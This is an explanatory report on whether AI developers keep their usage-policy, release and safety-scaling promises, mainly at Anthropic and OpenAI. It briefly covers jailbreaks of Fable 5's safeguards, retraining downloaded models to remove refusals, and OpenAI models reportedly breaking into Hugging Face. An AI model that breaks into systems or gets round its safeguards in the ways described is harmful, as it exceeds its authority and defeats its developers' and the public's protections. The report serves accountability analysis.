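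Anthropic's refusal was costly, unlike its pledge to keep ads out of Claude. The company told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government's measures took effect. The refusal is good evidence that a developer can keep a limit under heavy pressure. But Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions for the same customer, and the limit on surveillance protects only Americans. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons largely because of what "today's technology" cannot do safely, so it could drop that limit without contradicting its stated reason once it judges Claude reliable enough.

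## How have AI usage policies changed, and are they enforced?

The Pentagon could negotiate over use restrictions, but most customers must accept the developer's published acceptable use policy or go elsewhere. These policies ban some uses outright, such as making sexual images of children. They allow others on conditions, for example that a qualified person checks the model's medical advice before a patient relies on it. They also set out how the developer may respond to a breach, usually by restricting or closing the account.

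Developers make their usage policies binding by writing them into customer contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include its policy in the agreement with every individual user of Claude, and Anthropic holds government customers who buy through a reseller to the same policy.

Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, compared the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). He counted 127 different restrictions, and developers varied widely in how many they imposed and which ones. Some restrictions protected the developer more than the public, such as a ban on customers building a competing model. Developers alone decided what counted as acceptable, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

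### Anthropic's election rules

Anthropic has published five versions of its usage policy, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). They took effect on September 15, 2023; June 6, 2024; June 26, 2024; September 15, 2025; and November 12, 2026. Anthropic tightened its rules on elections once and then loosened them twice.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited only businesses from using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying. In June 2024, five months before a US presidential election, the company extended the ban to all users. Under its *Usage Policy* (2024), they could not "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, that rule prohibited a parent from using Claude to write a leaflet for a school funding vote.

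Anthropic gave up the broad ban in September 2025, explaining in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the ban had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept its bans on deceiving voters and disrupting elections, and also banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Campaigns matched messages to voters long before chatbots, but a language model makes it cheap to write a separate message for every voter.

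Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dropped the targeting ban in November 2026. It still prohibits spreading false information about candidates or voting, impersonating a campaign, and sending voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. It also bans disrupting an election and using deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. But a campaign can now ask Claude to write a different honest message for each voter, which the 2025 policy prohibited.

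Other rules may still limit how a campaign gathers its data. Anthropic forbids users to track people's online activities or associations without their consent, including by analyzing data collected earlier. Studying each voter's social media posts might break that rule, but using only party registration and age probably would not. A separate clause bans compiling profiles of people to sell without their agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Since Anthropic no longer prohibits personalized persuasion in itself, that clause may not stop a firm from selling voter profiles for that purpose.

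Journalists disagreed about the direction of the change. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in Engadget that Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. *Anthropic змінює політику використання, щоб заборонити втручання у вибори* (Сизов, 2026), in a Ukrainian outlet, also reported new bans on election interference. But *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), written for German product teams, reported that Anthropic was dropping its blanket ban on personalized outreach to voters, and Rijo reported the same.

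The German account and Rijo's are closer to the text. Much of what looked new in the election rules already existed. Anthropic explained in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it already prohibited fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and had gathered scattered rules into one section. The 2024 policy also banned false information about how to vote. Anthropic announced the update on October 8, but it took effect on November 12, nine days after Election Day, so the ban on targeting voters still applied throughout the midterm campaign.

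Anthropic was fairly open both times it loosened its policy, giving about a month's notice, and it kept the bans on deception. It also had good reason to narrow the 2024 ban, which covered much ordinary political speech. The case for dropping the targeting rule is weaker, because Anthropic had specifically kept that rule in 2025 when it lifted the rest.

### Anthropic's other rules

Outside elections, Anthropic has tightened some limits and loosened others. The table compares the policies of June 2024 and November 2026.

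| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and media content published automatically | Human review and disclosure required | No longer on the high-risk list | Loosened |
| Inferring people's emotions | Banned | Allowed for medical or safety reasons | Loosened |
| Scoring people's trustworthiness or social behavior | Banned | Banned without notice or consent | Loosened |
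| Paying an insurance claim | Human review required | Human review not required | Loosened |
| Weapons | No design, marketing or distribution | No design, including targeting software; only illegal sales banned | Tightened on design, loosened on sales |
| Tracking people without consent | Banned | Ban explicitly covers stored data and building tracking tools | Tightened |
| Machines that could injure someone | No specific rule | A qualified person must be able to stop the machine | Tightened |
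| Planting fake sources to steer search engines and AI answers | No specific rule | Banned | Tightened |
| Cruelty toward the AI models themselves | No rule | Banned if "sustained and needless" | Tightened |
| Sexually explicit content | Banned | Banned | Kept |

Most of the loosened rules had restricted ordinary customers, such as publishers, insurers and gun shops that want help with lawful advertising, while most of the tightened rules apply to people who deceive, spy on or endanger others. A company might make these changes to win more business, or because it had learned which of its first rules were too broad.

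Anthropic's policy on police use shows how a rewrite can matter even if it bans the same things. In 2023 the company banned all law enforcement uses except a short list open only to US agencies. By June 2024 it had opened the list to police elsewhere. The current policy instead lists prohibited police uses, such as having Claude decide or suggest whom to investigate or arrest, and adds a general ban on uses that impair people's liberties.

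Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its rewrite of the police rules did not change what was allowed. That may be true of the uses people had already thought of. But under the old rules Anthropic had to permit a new police use before anyone could try it, while now a new use is allowed unless it falls under one of the bans.

Anthropic has also loosened and then tightened its rules for high-risk decisions. In 2023 it banned automated decisions about individuals' credit, jobs and housing. In 2024 it allowed Claude to help with them if a qualified professional reviewed the result. In 2025 it described the conditions as applying only to output that consumers see, which could have exempted an employer that privately ranked job applicants. The 2026 policy explicitly covers screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, so such an employer clearly needs a human reviewer and must tell applicants about the AI.

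Anthropic also loosened a limit on its own use of data. It had not trained Claude on consumers' chats by default, but in August 2025 it announced that it would start doing so unless they opted out, MacRumors reported. The company did not drop this unilateral promise entirely, because users could refuse, but those who had chosen Claude for its privacy now had to opt out to keep their chats out of training.

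### OpenAI's rules, clause by clause

OpenAI's first big change was in how it checked its customers. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in early 2021 OpenAI did not let developers use its models to build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and it required its approval before they launched an application. It dropped the approval requirement in October 2022 and stopped requiring developers to register applications the next month, three weeks before it released ChatGPT. It would instead use automated and manual monitoring to look for violations after applications launched.

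An early version of OpenAI's rules also banned adult content and dating apps. The two most recent versions do not ban either for adults, although OpenAI still prohibits sexual content involving minors and intimate images made without consent.

In its changelog, OpenAI described the January 2024 version of its usage policies as clearer and more specific, but in that version it also deleted its ban on military use. Comparing the policy texts is therefore a more reliable way to see what changed than reading the changelog.

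The October 2025 version, reproduced in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), lists 30 prohibitions. In the version that took effect on November 20, 2026, OpenAI kept 24 of them word for word, reworded the other six, and added several new rules. Counting closely related edits as one change, there are 11 changes.

| Outcome | Number | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened | 2 | The rule on professional advice now covers AI tools offered to others, where it once covered any "provision" of such advice; OpenAI may grant partners exceptions to its restrictions case by case |
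| Tightened | 4 | Law enforcement uses need approval; human review must cover high-stakes actions as well as decisions; nobody may imply that an AI holds professional credentials; platforms that give others direct access to OpenAI's models need approval |
| Clarified, or brought in from other documents | 5 | More detail on child sexual abuse; two rules about minors merged; no training of substitute models on OpenAI's output; no extraction of a model's protected reasoning; national security principles added |

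Some of these classifications are debatable. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls the change on high-stakes uses a clarification. But the older rule covered only "decisions", while the new one also names transactions and submissions. An AI agent that files someone's immigration form without a human check arguably makes no decision, but it now clearly breaks the rule. OpenAI also describes the rules on training other models as existing restrictions. Counting the rules on training and on extracting reasoning as new would raise the number of tightened rules to six.

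The totals also don't reflect how much each clause matters. The clause on exceptions is short, but it could loosen many of the others for a particular customer. OpenAI already allowed national security uses with its approval. Since 2024, Anthropic has had a similar clause that lets it adjust restrictions in contracts with some government customers. Outsiders cannot tell from either company's published policy which rules apply to a customer with a special agreement.

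The change on professional advice followed a public misunderstanding. The 2025 version banned "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was involved, and people on social media concluded that ChatGPT would no longer discuss health or law. OpenAI executives replied that the model's behavior had not changed, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the revision mainly as an attempt to limit liability. The 2026 wording is looser and makes it much clearer that people may ask ChatGPT about their own contract or symptoms, but the practice probably did not change.

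OpenAI has kept its ban on political campaigning, with the same wording in both versions, but the ban's meaning depends on a separate help page. That page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a candidate's speech, think up slogans or analyze data. It may not use ChatGPT to write individualized messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one, or to decide which voter should get which message.

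OpenAI is now stricter than Anthropic on targeting, though it could loosen its ban by editing the help page, without changing the policy or adding to its changelog. In 2024, Anthropic's rule, read literally, was the broader of the two, because it would also have banned help with a candidate's speech.

### What enforcement looks like

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, graded ten leading developers in October 2023 and found that only three disclosed how they enforced their usage policies. Outsiders could not tell whether the other seven enforced their policies or only published them.

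A developer that hosts its own model can enforce its policies in several ways. In an early account of its election work, Anthropic listed changing the prompts on its consumer site, auditing customers that used its API, and suspending accounts in extreme cases. It also worked with Amazon and Google to find misuse by people who reached Claude through those companies' clouds. It now runs real-time safeguards that can block an answer before the user sees it. Customers doing legitimate security or biology work can apply for adjusted safeguards.

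Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for acting on violations. In 2023 it reserved the right to respond if it discovered a violation, and from 2024 if it "learned" of one. Since November 2026 it has needed only to "suspect" one. This lets it stop a dangerous user sooner but makes it easier to punish an innocent one. Anthropic softened the change by restoring a warning to its list of possible responses, an option that was in the 2023 policy but was later removed. OpenAI's policy states that users can appeal. Anthropic's enforcement clause does not mention appeals, though the company may still offer them.

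Election misuse seems to have been rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that share applies to the whole sample, it comes to roughly five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. On December 3, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had remained rare.

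Both reports come from the company that wrote the rules, and the main figures describe Claude.ai, its consumer app. A firm that sells voter-targeting software would more likely use the API, so its requests would not appear in those figures. A careful propagandist's request may also look harmless, because a made-up local news story reads much like a real one until someone notices that 50 linked websites have published it.

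Anthropic does find some of these networks. It reported in September 2026 that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic cited these cases when it rewrote its rules on deception the following month. These cases are good evidence that the company looks for violations and learns from them, but they also show that its existing bans had not stopped professional operators from using Claude.

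Much of the policy probably works without detection, because large customers have lawyers who read it. Cornelißen warned developers that a client or their own legal department could now hold them to the explicit wording, even where Anthropic had only clarified an old rule. For example, the policy now explicitly prohibits companies from analyzing individual employees' messages without their consent. This kind of compliance is weakest among the users the rules are most needed to stop, such as scammers, who don't have lawyers reviewing what they do.

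### Could a developer win in court?

Closing an account does not stop someone who opens another one or already has what they wanted from the model. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that a developer could go further and enforce its terms in a US court.

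Their argument starts with copyright, which normally makes a software license enforceable. Copying a program without permission is illegal, so its owner can grant permission on conditions and sue people who break them. But US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and no person writes the weights that make up most of a model, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. The text a model produces has the same problem. If nobody holds a copyright in the weights or the output, the developer may have nothing to license, and a user who breaks the terms does not infringe copyright.

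The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so it may not cover someone who got the model from a third party. Some US courts have ruled that federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that would create something close to a copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that this trend could defeat developers' claims too. They also expect the federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to give developers little help.

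Henderson and Lemley also note that people regularly broke these terms, but that when they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an order to stop the misuse. Developers had only suspended accounts. This fits the view that the terms are legally weak, though developers might also avoid suing because cases are slow, expensive and embarrassing.

The argument is strongest for models that people download. A developer that runs its own service can refuse to serve a customer without relying on a copyright or a court. Its customers have also clicked to accept the terms, and US courts often enforce agreements made that way. Henderson and Lemley themselves think bans on harmful uses would hold up better in court than bans on building rival models. A rule against running a disinformation campaign, for instance, looks much less like a private copyright than a rule against reusing a model's output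 does.

Even a developer with a valid contract might gain little by suing. Courts usually compensate the developer for its own losses, but a disinformation campaign mostly harms other people, who generally cannot sue under a contract they did not sign.

Henderson and Lemley also don't think every term should be enforceable, because broad terms can discourage honest research and competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. One such term is OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing", which means a researcher who looks for dangerous flaws without permission breaks the same list of rules as a fraudster. Anthropic also requires permission before anyone tries to get around its guardrails.

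### Why downloadable models are harder to police

A developer that hosts its own model can scan every request for signs of misuse, compare suspicious accounts, and update its filters when it finds new tricks. It gives up some of this control when another company hosts the model, as when the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI now requires platforms to get approval before passing on access, which lets it check such companies in advance, somewhat as it once checked every application.

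A developer loses nearly all of these tools when it releases a model for download. Users run the weights on their own computers, so the developer has no record of their requests. They can retrain the model to remove its refusals or pass copies to people who never saw the license. The developer has no accounts to close and, as Meta found with Llama, cannot recall the files. A stricter license for the next version does not apply to copies of the old one.

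The license can still give a hosting service a reason to remove copies that break its terms. But the developer can do little about users who ignore the license except sue them, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that would help.

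## Did AI developers keep their promises about releasing models?

A developer has the most control over a model before anyone outside the company can use it, so some of its most important promises concern when it will release a model, and to whom. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few selected users first and plans to add more, so widening access doesn't break the promise. In a conditional promise, the developer agrees not to release a model, or not to train a stronger one, until it meets a condition, usually that its safeguards are good enough. Widening access then keeps the promise only if the developer has met the condition, and the developer usually decides whether it has.

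OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smaller versions because it feared misuse. It released the largest version later that year, as it had planned, so it broke no promise.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic combined a staged release with a condition. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations to help them secure important software. The caution had some basis. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

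In a passage of the announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan" to release Mythos Preview generally, which is a forecast. It eventually wanted all its users to have models of the same class, but it first needed to "make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It intended to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model.

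On June 2 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic wrote that this model's safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

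Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes it as one of two configurations of a new model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. They pass these requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. The other configuration, Mythos 5, lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners at first, with selected biology researchers to follow. The forecast about Mythos Preview therefore held. Anthropic's newer public model, Claude Fable 5.2, keeps the safeguards and still routes flagged requests to weaker models.

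Whether Anthropic met its condition depends on which version of the condition is used. In April it had asked only for progress on safeguards, which it clearly made. In June it set a stricter condition, that safeguards be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". It reported that outside testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board, in more than 1,000 hours of trying. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic also conceded that probably nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. That is a sensible standard, but many readers would expect more from "reliably prevent".

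Anthropic's June 2 statement is harder to explain. The company later said that it and outside testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so it must have had a fair idea of how well they worked. One possible explanation is that it gave up some precision. On June 2 it had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and a week later it settled for strong ones, which sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Still, Anthropic had said in the June 2 post that robustness was what was missing, so its customers had no reason to expect a release within days.

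Anthropic had reasons to release Fable 5 quickly. The model cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and the company expected many others to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also argued that scientists and software engineers would benefit. Business customers lost some privacy as part of the safety case, because Anthropic began keeping all their traffic with these models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic needed the data to spot new jailbreaks and promised not to train models on it.

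### When the government decides who gets a model

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government relied on export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to ensure it complied. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

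Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given no details of its concern but seemed to have learned of a jailbreak. The technique Anthropic reviewed amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its account is right, the jailbreak doesn't show that it broke its condition, because the new safeguards were meant to block abilities that other models lacked.

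Anthropic objected that a general rule of withdrawing products over one narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported the company's June 30 announcement that the government had lifted the restrictions. Access returned on July 1.

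OpenAI faced a milder version of this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that on June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, to about 20 partners approved by Washington. Sam Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. An executive order had just asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for review. *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*, from Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI planned a wider release in the coming weeks and opposed making such previews permanent.

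OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to partners first and to the public 13 days later, on July 9, as it had announced it would do in stages (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). But the government had asked for the first stage, so the episode is poor evidence of how long OpenAI would choose to hold back a model on its own.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's broadest promise covered training as well as release. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as being able to substantially help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to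 temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Under the policy's second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

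Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. The table compares the second version's rules for a model whose safeguards are not ready with those in the third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Second version (2024) | Third version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
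| All close rivals have strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's measures match theirs |
| At least one close rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No commitment to delay |

The commitments in the last column apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The bottom row describes the situation Anthropic considers likely, for which it no longer makes the promise. By the standard used for other firms' limits, Anthropic loosened its promise. But it kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and committed to maintaining them whatever its rivals do. It moved its goal of protecting its models from theft by most governments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

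Later revisions added that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so. That is an intention, and nobody could show that Anthropic had not considered a pause strongly enough.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It has since both strengthened and weakened these commitments. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the reports. In July it stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

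Anthropic (2026) said its main reason for the rewrite was that a pause by one careful developer might leave the least careful ones setting the pace. It also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It added that the US government had little interest in safety rules, and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company alone.

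Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly agreed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on his post on LessWrong, an online forum, recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any lab's safety promises.

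Williams and Freund noted that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its references to hacking, which earlier versions had listed as an ability under assessment. About six weeks later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The company was stricter than its list of risks required, since releasing the model would not have broken any commitment on that list.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

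OpenAI rewrote its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 and gave models two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

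The new text also contained a clause about rivals. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Press coverage concentrated on that sentence, but the full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this. It may then lower its safeguards only if:

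- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unguarded model would raise the risk to everyone, and OpenAI's safeguards could then do less to reduce it. If people can already get dangerous help elsewhere, a strict filter on ChatGPT mostly inconveniences honest users.

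Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". Their worry is reasonable despite the conditions. A firm that only has to stay more protective than a careless rival can weaken its safeguards a great deal, and firms with such clauses can each use the others' reductions to justify their own. The first condition is the main barrier to this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. It is easier to check whether the company has announced a change, as the clause requires.

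Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework was not "much of a commitment" even without the clause, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

The rewrite also removed persuasion and manipulation from the framework. OpenAI stopped testing models for these dangers before release and said it would rely on its usage rules and monitoring instead. One safety researcher told Fortune that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure in advance. But the change replaced a check on the model with rules for its users, including the ban on political campaigning.

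The criticism of 2025 did not anticipate how the two companies' policies now differ. OpenAI starts with high safeguards and must justify lowering them, while Anthropic, under the third version of its policy, starts at a lower level and goes higher only in particular circumstances. On paper, OpenAI's clause is now stricter. Several states now require large developers to publish frameworks like these. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

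### Is a promise that depends on rivals more honest?

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to accept it. They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why, which they think was best. A strict promise can also distort the evidence, since a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a motive not to detect the crossing.

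This defense depends on a prediction that Anthropic would not have paused, and Anthropic had some control over whether that came true. Even a promise that a firm might break has some force, because breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund concede that a risk report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will cause a firm much less trouble than a broken pledge. They also point out that a company that blames the lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

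Making a promise conditional on what rivals do is easier to justify for pauses than for use restrictions. Two days after the rewrite, Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms although rivals were willing to supply it. The refusal still served a purpose after OpenAI took the business, because Anthropic did not want its own model used for mass surveillance. A pause is meant to reduce the danger from AI as a whole, and it may reduce it very little if other developers carry on. A pause by a developer that is well ahead can do more, because the new danger then comes mostly from its own model, and Anthropic still promises to delay in that case.

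In August 2026 OpenAI provided some evidence that a developer can keep such a promise. It had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that point, and it paused some of its work, the first time it had done so over safety. The pause came weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the break-in.

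The pause was limited. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that it was not a development freeze, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. In October, AFP reported that the public was using a model called GPT-6 Astra, among other things to read old ciphers. Two weeks is a short delay for a leading developer, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI takes its thresholds seriously than that it would wait long enough for a rival to overtake it.

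## How many promises are kept?

A failure rate taken from news coverage will be too high, because kept promises rarely make the news. A firm usually keeps a promised limit by not doing something, which gives journalists nothing to report. Wikipedia has long refused to carry ads, for example, but its continued refusal is not news. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was one of the few kept promises to get coverage.

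### Why a list of broken promises gives no rate

Suppose that firms make 100 promises and break 20 of them. The press reports 16 of the 20 broken promises and 4 of the 80 kept ones. Someone who collects the coverage finds 20 promises, 16 of them broken, and concludes that firms break 80% of their promises, when the true figure is 20%.

The size of the error depends on how much more likely the press is to report a broken promise than a kept one. In this example, firms break one promise for every four they keep, but the press reports four broken promises for every kept one, so a broken promise is 16 times more likely to be reported. A reader who knew this factor could correct for it, but no such figure exists for technology firms.

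Some collections leave out kept promises. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* gathers inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies and their leaders. Such a list can prove that companies break promises, but it would look the same if they had kept nearly all their others.

Climate targets are a rare case in which researchers have tracked a full set of corporate promises. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 633 reported meeting their target, 88 missed it, and the researchers could not find an outcome for the other 320. The failure rate was between about 8.5%, if none of the 320 failed, and 39%, if all of them did.

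The press hardly covered either result. It reported 3 of the 88 failures and ran 14 articles about the 633 successes, so it was only about one and a half times as likely to cover a failure as a success. All three firms in the news had already admitted their failure. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 16 of those reports explicitly acknowledged it.

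Press coverage can overstate or understate how often firms break their promises. A loosened limit at OpenAI or Meta probably gets more attention than a missed emissions target, but reporters can still miss a quiet change. The Intercept noticed within two days that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use without announcing it, but nobody knows how many similar edits reporters have missed.

The share of promises kept also depends on how promises are counted and over what period. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement about ads could count as one promise or five. Any survey between 2014 and mid-2025 would have counted WhatsApp's promise of no ads as kept. A useful figure would be the share of promises that firms keep for, say, five years, but the AI industry is too young to have many promises that old.

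### Promises that held

Kept promises need as much scrutiny as broken ones. Keeping a promise that nobody wanted to break is little evidence of how a firm behaves under pressure, and a promise that outsiders cannot check may not have been kept.

Wikipedia and the messaging app Signal refuse ads, but nonprofits run them and donations pay most of their costs. They have no shareholders asking for advertising revenue, and ads might drive donors away. WhatsApp's promise of encryption and Google's promise to stop scanning Gmail for ad targeting were also easy to keep, because neither stopped the firm from selling targeted ads. An easy promise is as good for users as a hard one while it lasts, but it gives regulators much weaker evidence of what the firm will do next.

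Other promises are hard to verify, such as Amazon's pause on police use of face comparison and OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's promise is also less than a year old, as is Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude.

Anthropic kept its last two military limits despite the Pentagon's threats, a much harder test than OpenAI's two-week pause. This does not show that the Pentagon obeyed those limits.

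Regulators can act to enforce some promises. The FTC went to court over Toysmart's customer list, and the European Commission can enforce Google's commitments on Fitbit data.

### Scoring AI companies' commitments

Researchers can avoid relying on the news by checking every promise on a fixed list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for eight commitments that 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and labeling AI-generated images.

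The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores in the same section average 17%.

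Wang and colleagues counted missing public evidence as failure, so these figures do not measure how many promises were kept. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore guard its weights well, keep its methods private for security reasons, and score zero. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

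Other choices raised the scores. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models but received full marks for labeling such content. Without those marks, the average would be about 50%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that contradicted it. They disclosed these choices and attributed many of them to the vague wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

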